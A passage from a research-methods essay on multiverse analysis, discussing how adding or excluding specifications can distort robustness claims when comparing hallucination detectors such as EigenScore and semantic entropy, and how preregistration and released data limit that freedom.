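Critics say researchers can make any result look fragile by adding bad specifications. A recent analysis of political science used 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in the field were not robust. Katrin Auspurg replied that many specifications violated basic statistical assumptions, and the estimates became more stable once she removed the unjustified specifications. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) also warns that too many alternatives can hide a real effect. Adding near-identical specifications can also make a result look more robust than it is. Linde, Sun and colleagues give the example of someone who calculates the mean of a billion numbers a million times, leaving out a different number each time.

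The EigenScore comparison is just as easy to pad. If the team adds three more ROUGE cut-offs that all give the same winners as the first, EigenScore wins 20 of 30 specifications. If the team instead adds three more language-model judges that agree with GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy wins 25 of 30. Excluding inferior options prevents the first kind of padding. Reporting results separately for each judge makes both kinds visible, because extra copies then add rows without changing the existing ones.

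Another objection is that a multiverse averages answers to different questions. This objection is valid for a single average over trivia and summaries, or over two rules for refusals, but not for a report that keeps those results separate. When nobody knows whether two options are equivalent, though, keeping their results separate leaves the team without a single answer.

The most serious objection is that researchers gain a new freedom when they choose which options the multiverse includes. In the design with 288 specifications, a team that kept at least one option for each choice could pick from 11,907 different sets, including the full one, and publish whichever set favoured its detector. Preregistration limits this freedom only if the team commits to its options before seeing any results on the test questions. An outside reviewer, or an agent that sees the options but not the results,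 can challenge exclusions that look convenient. If the team releases the individual scores and labels, critics can redo the analysis with a different set.

None of these measures can reveal an error that every specification shares, such as a false reference answer.
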